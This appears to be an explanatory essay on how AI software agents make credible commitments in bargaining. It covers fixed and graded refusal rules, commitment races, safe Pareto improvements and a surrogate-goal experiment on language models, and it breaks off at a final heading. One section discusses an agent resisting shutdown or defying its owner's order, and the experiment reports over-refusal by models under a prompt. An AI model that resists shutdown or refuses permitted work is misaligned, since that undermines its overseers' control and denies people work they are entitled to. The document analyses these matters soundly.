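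Now suppose the buyer takes a pill that makes him keep forgetting how long he has been at the bazaar, and the seller sees him take it. The seller can no longer convince the buyer that he is stubborn by holding out, because the buyer never remembers it. Schlegel and Sun show that there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always offers 4,000 dollars, the seller gives in, and the buyer gains 8,000 dollars.

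No such pill exists for people, but a software agent could answer each message with a fresh copy that knows the rules and not the history. Attestation could show that the program deletes its memory. The seller in the example still has no pill of his own. The proof also covers only the agent, so an owner who remembers the negotiation can still step in and raise the offer. Forgetting adds little in the ultimatum game, because there is only one offer and so no history to forget.

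### Stopping an agent and overruling it

All these safeguards are meant to keep the owner from interfering, while developers are trying to make sure that people can interfere with AI systems. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) notes that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown. Microsoft isn't yet training models on the draft. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027.

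A responder that lets its owner shut it down can still refuse credibly. If the owner shuts it down after an offer of 1 dollar, there is no deal and the proposer gets nothing, just as it would after a refusal. The possibility of shutdown therefore gives the proposer no reason to offer less. The refusal stops being credible only if the owner can make the responder accept, or can shut it down and accept the offer some other way.

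Shutdown does weaken threats of active harm. Suppose Alice threatens to destroy Bob's money, at a cost to herself of 500 dollars, and gives a software agent control of the button. If Bob refuses to pay, she saves 500 dollars by switching the agent off before it acts, and Bob can foresee this. Requiring all agents to accept shutdown would therefore hinder this kind of extortion more than it would hinder refusals.

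Leskelä sees another obstacle to threats. Many ways of verifying a commitment require some effort from the other side, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. Simple destructive devices are an exception, since their targets can easily understand them. A responder's commitment to refuse falls between these cases, because the proposer would prefer that it didn't exist and may even refuse to look at it, but reading a two-line rule takes hardly any effort.

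Meaningful control could include more than a stop button, though, since an owner may also want to correct a mistaken threshold. Leskelä counts the difficulty of doing so among the main drawbacks of automatic commitments. She notes that nuclear deterrence has led to mistaken near-launches because of unforeseen details, such as unusual weather. An owner whose agent refuses by mistake normally loses only the deal, but that loss can be large.

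A model that defied its owner's order to accept 1 dollar would be resisting human control. If the smart contract imposes the restriction instead, the model can obey the order and sign, but the contract still won't pay. The owner has restricted its own choices, as Schelling's board of directors did when it sent out a buyer with a fixed limit.

The owner can also keep the power to change the threshold if any change takes effect too late for the current deal. Suppose a new threshold requires seven days' notice and the contract returns the customer's money after three days. The owner can then correct the threshold for later negotiations but can't lower it in time to accept 1 dollar in this one.

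Some owners will want an emergency override that works at once. They could give it to someone who gains nothing from the deal, such as a safety officer. The commitment can still work, because a proposer does better by offering 5 dollars than 1 dollar if it expects the officer to let the 1-dollar offer through less than about 56 percent of the time. If the owner holds the override instead, the proposer should expect the owner to use it whenever a low offer arrives.

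## Refusing with a probability instead of always

A fixed threshold loses the whole deal when two owners honestly disagree about what is fair. When the business partners divide their 10,000 dollars, one partner's agent offers 3,000, the other's refuses anything below 5,000, and both partners get nothing. The second agent could avoid this by accepting 3,000, but proposers who knew it would accept would have a reason to adopt whatever standard of fairness justified offering 3,000.

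Instead of always refusing an offer that is too low, a responder can accept it some of the time. If it refuses often enough, proposers gain nothing by offering too little, and most honest disagreements still end in a deal.

### Deals that are worse for both sides

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an early version of this idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agents can read each other's code, so each can rely on what the other will do. Cooperating throughout gives them 12 each, which Yudkowsky takes as the fair result. If they can't agree, they defect throughout and get 8 each.

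Suppose that if you cooperate in all four rounds, the other agent will cooperate in three and defect in one. You would get 9 and it would get 14. You would get only 8 by refusing, but Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse anyway, because agents that know you would accept this deal will never offer you a better one.

Suppose the other agent sincerely believes that the fair result is 11 for you and 13 for itself. If you agree to that, you give other agents a reason to hold similar beliefs. But Yudkowsky would accept a deal that gave you 10 and the other agent 11. The other agent would have got 12 by agreeing with you, so it gains nothing from its different standard. It can accept this deal too, because you get less than the 11 it considers your fair share. You both still get more than 8.

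Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than under the fair one. An agent could list the deals it would accept, starting with the fair one at 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. If the other agent has a similar list and neither has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should be able to reach a compromise.

### How often to accept

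When two sides split ten dollars, every accepted offer hands out the whole sum, so no accepted split is worse for both sides than another. Accepting an offer only some of the time can make both sides worse off on average. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal suggested accepting the 11–13 deal with 80 percent probability. The other agent then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get by agreeing that 12 each is fair, while you average 10.4.

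At exactly 80 percent, the other agent has no reason to prefer the fair deal, so the probability has to be slightly lower. Let F be what the proposer gains over no deal under the fair split, and G what it gains if the responder accepts its actual offer. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer's average gain is p × G. This is less than F if

p < F / G.

In the example, F is 12 − 8 and G is 13 − 8, which gives four fifths. In the 10-dollar game, with a fair share of 5 dollars and nothing for either side without a deal, the responder should accept an offer of x with a probability just below 5/(10 − x). This is graded refusal:

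| Offer | Chance of acceptance, just under | Proposer's average, just under | Responder's average, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% (always accepted) | 5.00 (exactly) | 5.00 (exactly) |
| 4 | 5/6, or 83.3% | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 5/7, or 71.4% | 5.00 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 5/8, or 62.5% | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 5/9, or 55.6% | 5.00 | 0.56 |

The responder refuses 1 dollar just over four times in nine, the same 44 percent that makes a proposer prefer the fair offer.

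If a proposer insists on offering 4 dollars, a responder with a fixed threshold of 5 dollars gets nothing, while one that uses graded refusal averages 3.33 dollars. In the partners' dispute, the second agent would accept 3,000 dollars about five times in seven and average 2,143 dollars.

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggests raising the fraction to the power 1.01 to keep the acceptance probability below the limit. The responder then accepts an offer of 4 dollars 83.2 percent of the time and an offer of 1 dollar 55.2 percent of the time. The proposer averages 4.99 dollars from the first offer and 4.97 from the second, so it does best by offering 5.

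When an offer is unfair, the bargainers still lose part of the sum on average. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) gives a reason to expect some loss. If a bargaining system always chooses a deal that nobody can improve on without hurting somebody else, and meets a few other conditions, liars can exploit it in some situations. An agent following Yudkowsky's rule gives up a little money to remove the incentive to misstate what is fair.

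The responder still has to be committed, because when a random draw requires it to refuse 4 dollars, it would rather have the money, just as a responder with a fixed threshold would.

### A penalty of three cents

With Yudkowsky's exponent, a proposer loses only about 3 cents on average by offering 1 dollar instead of 5, so a small error about the proposer's payoffs can undo the deterrence. Suppose the proposer would get 7 cents from somebody else if the deal fell through. The responder refuses 1 dollar 45 percent of the time, so the 7 cents add just over 3 cents to the low offer's average return, making it slightly better than offering 5 dollars. If the proposer would get 2 dollars elsewhere, as proposers in the Jena experiment did in euros, the low offer brings in about 5.87 dollars on average.

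The responder can correct for this if it knows about the 2 dollars. If it still thinks 5 dollars each is fair, the proposer gains 3 dollars from the fair split and 7 from an accepted offer of 1, so the chance of acceptance has to be below three sevenths, or 43 percent. But the responder might think an equal split of the 8 dollars that a deal adds is fairer. The proposer's fair share is then 6 dollars, its fair gain is 4, and the limit rises to 57 percent. A proposer therefore has a reason to hide its alternative from a responder that thinks 5 dollars each is fair, and to exaggerate it to one that wants to split what the deal adds.

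A proposer benefits especially from having someone else to deal with after a refusal. Yudkowsky warns that selling someone half as many paperclips, at a less fair price, doesn't deter them if they can buy the other half next door on the same terms. A proposer with 10 dollars to split averages about 7.21 dollars by offering 1 to the first responder and, if refused, 5 to a second.

Letting the proposer try again with the same responder is just as bad. If the responder makes a new random draw for each offer, it will accept 1 dollar within five attempts about 98 percent of the time. If it instead makes one draw and keeps it for the whole negotiation, a proposer that starts at 1 dollar and adds a dollar after each refusal will still average 7.72 dollars. Graded refusal therefore works only if a refusal ends the negotiation.

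The proposer may also like to gamble. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about using graded refusal at work, objects that the method gives over-optimistic opponents an excuse to make low offers. A sales agent whose owner pays a bonus only for keeping 7 dollars or more has a similar reason to risk a low offer, whereas a fixed threshold of 5 dollars would leave it no chance of the bonus.

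A responder can allow for errors by refusing more often. To make every unfair offer cost the proposer at least 50 cents on average, it would accept an offer of 1 dollar with probability 50 percent and an offer of 4 dollars with probability 75 percent. Its average payoff when offered 4 dollars then falls from 3.33 dollars to 3.00. The responder loses the most from these extra refusals in mild disagreements, which are the most likely to be honest.

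If the deal includes goods or delivery dates, the responder may also misjudge how good an offer is. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies a player who claims resources and a responder who sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict then happens with positive probability, and there is more of it when the responder observes claims less accurately. If the players meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when the claimant sees the same signal of the claim, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it. This suggests that a graded responder should publish the value it assigns to an offer along with its rule.

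### Responders that accept anything

Graded refusal also has to deter proposers that might be dealing with someone softer. Suppose a share q of responders accept any offer, and the proposer can't tell them apart from the rest. By demanding 9 dollars instead of 5, it gains 4 dollars from each soft responder. Let D be the average amount it loses by making the same demand of a graded responder. The demand doesn't pay if

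(1 − q) × D ≥ 4q, or D ≥ 4q / (1 − q).

If q is 0.1, the penalty has to be at least 0.4/0.9, or about 44 cents. The proposer must then average no more than 4.56 dollars against a graded responder, so the responder can accept 1 dollar at most 50.6 percent of the time. Overall, the proposer then averages 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 4.56, or about 5 dollars, the same as it gets from a fair offer.

The same calculation gives the highest safe chance of acceptance for other offers:

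| Offer | No soft responders | 10% soft | 30% soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.3% | 81.5% | 76.2% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 58.3% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 50.6% | 36.5% |

Many software agents could be soft responders. One of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested gave a minimum of a few cents out of 10 dollars. If one responder in six behaved like that, the penalty would have to be 80 cents.

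Yudkowsky uses a similar argument to explain why people refuse so often. Suppose responders normally accept 3 dollars 70 percent of the time, which leaves the proposer 4.90 dollars on average. If more than one responder in 14 is a softer type he calls a "dove", who accepts 3 dollars 90 percent of the time, the proposer does better by offering everyone 3 dollars than by offering an even split.

In an experiment he quotes, people accepted 96 percent of 5-dollar offers, 79 percent of 4-dollar offers and 45 percent of 3-dollar offers. Proposers would have averaged 4.80, 4.74 and 3.15 dollars from these offers. People came close to the graded rule at 4 dollars, but they refused 3 dollars far more often than it requires. Doves don't fully explain this, because the acceptance rates already include any doves in the sample. The 3-dollar offers would have earned proposers less than the 5-dollar offers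 even with far fewer refusals.

### Whose fair share?

The formula takes the fair share as given. Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal assumes a "magical" method of finding it, because there is no standard scale for comparing how much two agents value an outcome. For the 10-dollar game, he later suggested the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds to the deal across every order in which the parties could join. Neither player can get anything alone, so each gets 5 dollars. The partners disagree about this kind of choice, since one thinks the size of an investment should matter.

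A responder can still choose a greedy standard under graded refusal. If it declares that 9 dollars is its fair share, it accepts 5 dollars just under one time in five. A proposer interested only in money averages just under 1 dollar by offering 5 and gets 1 dollar by offering 9, so it offers 9.

The proposer needs a standard of its own to resist this. Yudkowsky suggests that, when a responder accepts nothing below 9 dollars, the proposer could offer 9 half the time and 1 otherwise. The responder then averages 4.50, less than the 5 dollars it would get from an even split. To keep that average below 5 dollars, the proposer has to offer 9 with a probability below 5/9, or about 55.6 percent.

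Both partners' agents could use graded rules. The second agent accepts 3,000 dollars five times in seven, leaving aside the small margin below the limit. The first agent averages 5,000 whether it offers 3,000 or 5,000, but it doesn't want the second to average more than 3,000, which it considers the second's fair share. It can offer 5,000 dollars 30 percent of the time and 3,000 otherwise. The second agent then averages

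0.3 × 5,000 + 0.7 × 5/7 × 3,000 = 3,000 dollars.

The partners fail to reach a deal 20 percent of the time and lose 2,000 dollars on average, instead of all 10,000.

Each partner gets the amount that the other considers fair for them. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal, Armstrong suggested making this the rule, without random refusals. The larger investor would get 5,000 dollars, the smaller one 3,000, and nobody would get the remaining 2,000. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the agents would get 11 and 12, which is better for both than the 10 and 11 that Yudkowsky was willing to accept.

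Under Armstrong's rule, an agent can't increase its own share by changing its standard, because its standard affects only what the other side gets. For the same reason, it loses nothing by declaring that the other side deserves very little. One commenter imagines "pirates", agents that care first about their own payoff but choose the worst outcome for others when their own payoff is the same. Armstrong's rule would let pirates hurt the other side without losing anything, and an agent could also threaten to do this. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an agent that lowers the other side's payoff also lowers its own, and even a tiny loss is enough to restrain a pirate.

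Another commenter suggests giving the unclaimed money to a third agent so that nothing is lost. One of the first two agents could then secretly bribe the third to return part of it, much as side deals could defeat a smart contract.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017), by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, gives a formal version for any number of players in a section called "Nonexploited Bargaining". Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure keeps only the outcomes that are in every player's set, then picks one where switching to another remaining outcome can't help any player without hurting another. To guarantee that some outcome remains, each player must have a response that leaves it unexploited in its own view whatever the others do, and these responses must vary without sudden jumps.

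One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 1 if they cooperate, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Under Armstrong's rule, each would get 0.8. Under their rule, each also insists that for every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall a tenth of a unit short of 0.8. Both then cooperate with a probability of 23/30 and get about 0.77. Each loses the extra 0.03 so that both have an incentive not to skew the standard.

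The procedure can leave more than one outcome, in which case it picks one arbitrarily. It also assumes that every player can access the others' probabilities of acting, which companies' negotiating agents ordinarily can't do.

### Checking the random draw

A proposer can see whether Firm refused an offer of 4 dollars, but it can't tell from one acceptance whether a graded responder followed its rule. The rule has the responder accept that offer about 83 percent of the time, so the responder may have followed its random draw or ignored it. A long record helps, because a responder that accepted 95 of 100 offers of 4 dollars was probably ignoring some of its draws. A single large deal provides no such record.

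*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company and tried graded refusal in an annual performance review. The employee promised to stay for certain after the highest rating, with a 90 percent chance after an average one, 70 percent after a below-average one, and 50 percent if put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll. The employee had offered to hash the seed of a random number generator, the number that determines its output, but the boss didn't think this was necessary.

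A hash would have shown that the employee didn't change the seed afterwards. It wouldn't have shown that the seed was random, because someone who wanted to stay could try many seeds and hash one that gave the right result. Both sides therefore need to contribute to the draw:

1. Before the offer, the responder picks a number from 0 to 99, attaches a long random string and publishes the hash.
2. The proposer sends its offer with its own number from 0 to 99.
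3. The responder reveals its number and the string, and the proposer checks them against the hash.
4. They add the two numbers and keep the last two digits. The responder accepts if the result is below the percentage in its published rule.

If the responder chose 71 and the proposer chose 48, the sum is 119 and the result is 19. The responder accepts an offer of 4 dollars whenever the result is below 83, so it accepts here. Neither side can control the result alone, because the responder fixes its number first and the proposer chooses without knowing it.

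But the proposer and responder can control the outcome together. Once the proposer has decided to offer 1 dollar, both do better if the responder accepts. The responder can secretly reveal its number, and the proposer can then choose its own number to produce an acceptance. A proposer that expects this help will make the low offer.

The random number therefore has to come from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery drawn after the proposer has made its offer. The smart contract that holds the 10 dollars can apply the published rule to that number and release the money only if the result is an acceptance. It should allow only one offer per deal, since a second offer would give the proposer another chance at acceptance. The companies have to trust whoever reports the lottery result to the contract, and they could still try to get around a refusal with a side payment or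 a new contract.

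## When both agents commit to incompatible demands

The smart contract that pays out only if the responder gets at least 5 dollars could instead pay out only if the proposer keeps at least 9. The responder would then have to choose between 1 dollar and nothing. Hashes, attestation and readable code work equally well for fair and greedy demands, so anything that lets a responder credibly refuse 1 dollar also lets a proposer credibly refuse to offer more.

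A contract that is on record before the other side acts decides the split. But if both companies write their contracts at the same time, and one demands 9 of the 10 dollars while the other demands 5, no split satisfies both and they get nothing. Neither agent learned of the other's commitment in time to adjust.

### When both sides try for everything

In 2008, the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen modelled two bargainers who can each try to bind themselves before they negotiate. An attempt slightly reduces a bargainer's payoff and may fail. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, a later paper that builds on their model, summarises the result by saying that aggressive and incompatible attempts may be unavoidable if bargainers can commit only before the negotiation and can't be sure of succeeding.

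In a small example, two agents have 10 dollars to divide. Each can pay 1 cent to try to commit to taking all 10, and an attempt works 80 percent of the time. If only one attempt works, that agent takes everything. If both work, they reach no deal. If neither works, they split the money equally.

Each agent does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. If the other agent tries, an agent that also tries gets 10 dollars in 16 percent of cases and 5 dollars in another 4 percent, for an average of 1.79 dollars after the fee. An agent that doesn't try gets 5 dollars in the 20 percent of cases where the other's attempt fails, for an average of 1 dollar. If the other agent doesn't try, trying brings 8.99 dollars on average after the fee, and not trying brings 5. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both agents therefore try, and each averages 1.79 dollars instead of the 5 it would get if neither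 tried.

An agent wouldn't do better by committing to 6 dollars instead of 10. If the other agent's attempt to commit succeeds, nothing is left to claim, and if it fails, the first agent could have had the full amount by demanding 10.

More reliable commitment devices make the outcome worse:

| Chance that an attempt works | Chance of no deal | Each agent's average, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3.74 |
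| 80% | 64% | 1.79 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.48 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.09 |

If attempts to commit never failed, an agent that expected the other to commit would give in and save the cent that an attempt costs. Ellingsen and Miettinen find two outcomes of this kind, in which one side takes everything, and a third in which the two sides very often end up in conflict.

Bargaining doesn't always break down when both sides can commit. In the Jena experiment, almost everyone in that position ended up asking for about half. The rules for backing down also matter. In Muthoo's model, the bargainers know each other's penalties for conceding and always reach a deal. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random. The two sides start with incompatible demands and reach a deal once one side's commitment lapses, and the terms are more equal if commitments lapse sooner. A software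 agent's commitment may never lapse, because binding the agent was meant to remove every way out.

### The race to commit first

An agent that can commit before its opponent has a strong reason to hurry. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they make threats they expect to work, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats, even those created just to exploit them. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

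Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. If Alice commits on Monday and Bob commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, her commitment can't have influenced his. But if Bob works out on Sunday what Alice is going to do and adapts to it, she has in effect moved first.

Learning or thinking about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage, since a clever agent might deduce the other side's commitment and then have to respect it. An agent that sees this has a reason to commit before it has thought much, when it knows less about what it is committing to.

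Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

These two standards often agree, but cases where they differ are easy to find. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 hours on a computer. Each hour is worth 1 dollar to either agent, but the second has work for only 5 hours. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives them 5 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 10 hours for the first and 5 for the second. The first therefore gets 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the second gets 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the first agent insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and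 the second insists on the Nash solution, their demands exceed the available time by 1 hour and 40 minutes, and each believes the other is demanding more than its fair share.

One objection is that an AI system clever enough to make such commitments would see the danger. Kokotajlo replies that the system is under pressure to commit early, before it has become that clever. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who could have been hurt if she had been able to make the threat binding.

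Another objection is that people seldom end up in such fights. But a programmer can write a lifelong grudge into an agent, while a person can't adopt one on a whim. Kokotajlo also expects reputation to restrain AI systems less than it restrains people, but he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

### Not giving in, not looking, and adapting

An agent could ignore any commitment that the other side made in order to exploit it, as the responder that insists on fairness does. But if the other side didn't expect to be ignored when it committed, both lose the deal.

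An agent could also avoid learning what the other has committed to until it has made its own commitment. If Bob does this, Alice gains nothing by hurrying to commit first. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it had committed. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The essay now claims only that its method can stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

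Refusing to read the other agent's program is risky because the other agent may refuse too. But reading it also has a disadvantage, as DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026). Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server where Bob can read it. Someone who reads it before committing probably plans to adapt to it, so Alice has a reason to add a clause that demands more from anyone who has read it.

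Suppose her program would demand 8 of the 10 dollars if Bob looked at it. He could then get 2 dollars for certain by looking and giving in. If he instead commits to demanding 5 dollars without looking, he gets 5 if her demand is compatible with his and nothing if it isn't. Committing blindly is better for him on average if the chance of a clash is below 60 percent, so he may knowingly accept a large risk of getting nothing.

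Bob could try to reduce the risk with a conditional program that demands 6 dollars at first and drops to 4 if Alice's demand is incompatible. But Alice then has a reason to demand 6 from any program that backs down. If Bob expects that, he may prefer a program that doesn't back down.

If Alice's reasoning is similar enough to Bob's, he might be able to choose a fair demand and expect her to do the same. DiGiovanni doubts that agents will often be this similar. Two agents might accept the same decision theory but describe the problem differently, or notice different evidence about each other.

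### Before and after the programs are known

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes these possibilities more generally. The model has two phases, and the second begins once each agent knows which program the other has settled on.

After that moment, the agents bargain. Each credibly reports its demands and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. They then either agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones. The programs they chose earlier determine how they decide.

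The earlier phase is where most of the strategy happens. At any time, an agent can do one of three things:

- commit to some restriction on the program it will use;
- open or close a channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments;
- prepare, for example by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

An agent can commit to some things now and leave the rest for later. For example, it could promise never to accept less than half. It could also hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or put a rule of impartial bargaining into a document that others can audit. Such partial commitments might protect the agent early without fixing a demand it would later regret.

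Closing a channel can serve the same purpose. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is bound by it. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand to influence her. She can close her channel until her own commitment is ready, to try to show him that committing first won't influence her.

Tennenholtz's program game has no such earlier phase, because both players submit complete programs at the same time. DiGiovanni also drops the assumption that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, which would require each to predict the other's program correctly. But an agent that learns enough to predict its opponent may lead the opponent to demand more, so it has a reason not to learn this.

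An agent may not learn much from its opponent's history, because most of that history probably comes from smaller deals and the opponent may have changed its views about other agents since then. The agent also can't always predict a rational opponent by asking what it would do itself, because rational agents may reason in different ways.

The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that the agents have no private information, and that only two of them interact, so reputation plays no part. Even under these favourable conditions, the agents can fail to make a deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. By the time they find out, both demands are fixed. Better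 verification would help only if each side got the information before it had to commit.

### Making a clash less expensive

If agents can't rule out incompatible commitments, they might at least reduce the losses. A comment on DiGiovanni's model suggests a penalty that grows with the overlap between their demands. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51.

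If x is the share each agent ends up with, then

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x),

which gives 47 percent. An overlap of 2 percent therefore costs them 6 percent of the pie instead of all of it. If both demanded 60 percent under a similar rule, each would be left with 20. Without the second part of the penalty, an agent that demanded 70 percent would still keep 49 against a firm opponent, so it might as well try its luck. This scheme has the same aim as graded refusal, but it requires each agent to be able to destroy part of what the other takes.

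A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off than they would have been without it, whatever the outcome of the original bargaining. It doesn't require choosing a suitable penalty. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who have agents bargain for them and can't assign probabilities to how the agents will play.

For example, suppose two countries would fight over territory worth 100. Each would win half the time, and the war would cost each of them 80, so each expects to lose 30. They could agree to make the same demands as before but hold a lottery if the talks fail, with each side's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. Each would then expect to gain 50 if the talks failed. They would have to agree on each side's chance of winning, but not on what division would be fair.

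DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply the idea to programs that can read each other. They define a safe Pareto improvement as a transformation f of the players' programs p for which

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every player i and every p,

with at least one player doing strictly better in some case. Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff.

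In their main example, two assistants have to schedule a meeting for their owners. If they choose different slots, the owners don't meet:

| Slot both assistants choose | First owner's payoff | Second owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its own owner's favourite, both owners get 0. A renegotiation program gives them a second chance:

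1. It contains a default program, which insists on its owner's favourite slot as before.
2. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too, and works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, such as slot 3, it chooses that. Otherwise, it follows its default.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each owner would expect to do at least as well with such a program as with its default alone. The result holds even if the owners predict each other incorrectly, but each must be certain that the other's program won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

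The owners could still disagree about which improvement to use, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list several outcomes that it would accept after a clash. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome that is on both. Each list can also depend on the other program. Otherwise, an assistant that added slot 3 to its list might get slot 3 even when the other assistant would have agreed to the first assistant's favourite slot.

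They show that each player will then be willing to use a program that, if both do so, guarantees each at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each owner gets at least 1. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the guarantee in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* as no less than a player's least preferred trade.

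This guarantee is weaker than the lottery between the two countries. A country that conceded all the territory would get 0, so the guarantee raises a country's payoff after a failed negotiation from −30 to 0, whereas the lottery would raise it to 50.

The proof also makes the strong assumptions that the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly and submit their own at the same time. Each must also be certain that the other won't respond to a longer list by withdrawing outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that the second algorithm, which uses lists, needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

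### Giving an agent something else to protect

Someone who expects threats can also act without the other side's cooperation by giving their agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal added so that threats will be aimed at it instead of at something the owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term the following year.

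Suppose Alice can press a button that destroys 10,000 dollars of Bob's money at a cost to her of 500, and she demands 1,000 dollars not to press it. Bob lets an agent decide whether to pay, and the agent minds Alice burning 500 dollars of her own money as much as it minds her destroying Bob's 10,000. She can now threaten to burn 500 dollars instead. The agent is just as likely to pay, so she loses nothing by switching. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob still has his 10,000 dollars. Alice has to believe that the agent has this goal, or she will keep threatening to press the button.

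She also has no particular reason to switch, since the two threats work equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to pay when she threatens his own money. But if she ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, he would have changed how his agent responds to real threats.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could behave this way. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a directory listing. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money that the rumours would have cost it.

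They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, or further training, on examples in which the model responded to both kinds of threat in the same way;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then translated it into an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation;
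- the same procedure with a model specially trained to translate.

The three steps ran in separate conversations so that the model making the final decision saw only an ordinary threat and couldn't reason that nobody would really be hurt.

The researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario. They compared how often it gave in to surrogate threats after the change with how often it had given in to ordinary threats before. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the plain prompt did much worse. The first two methods also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

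To look for side effects, the researchers used 1,216 situations in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Ideally, the surrogate goal would make no difference there:

| Method | Typical change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1–5% at most, depending on the model |
| Plain prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
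| Plain prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10% |

The plain prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4 had no such problem on those tests, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. The three-step procedure had little or no such effect on either model. With GPT-3.5, however, it gave the researchers usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model refused to translate many of the threats.

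All these models are old. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before the paper came out, and current models might follow the plain prompt much better. The starting behaviour was also partly artificial. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, so the researchers changed the instructions to get more varied and sensible responses before adding the surrogate goal.

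The experiment had no real Alice either, so it tested whether an agent would treat the two threats alike, but not whether a threatener would believe this and switch. An owner who secretly removed the surrogate goal would be no easier to catch than one who changed a model's acceptance threshold.

### Why the lost 10 dollars are harder to recover

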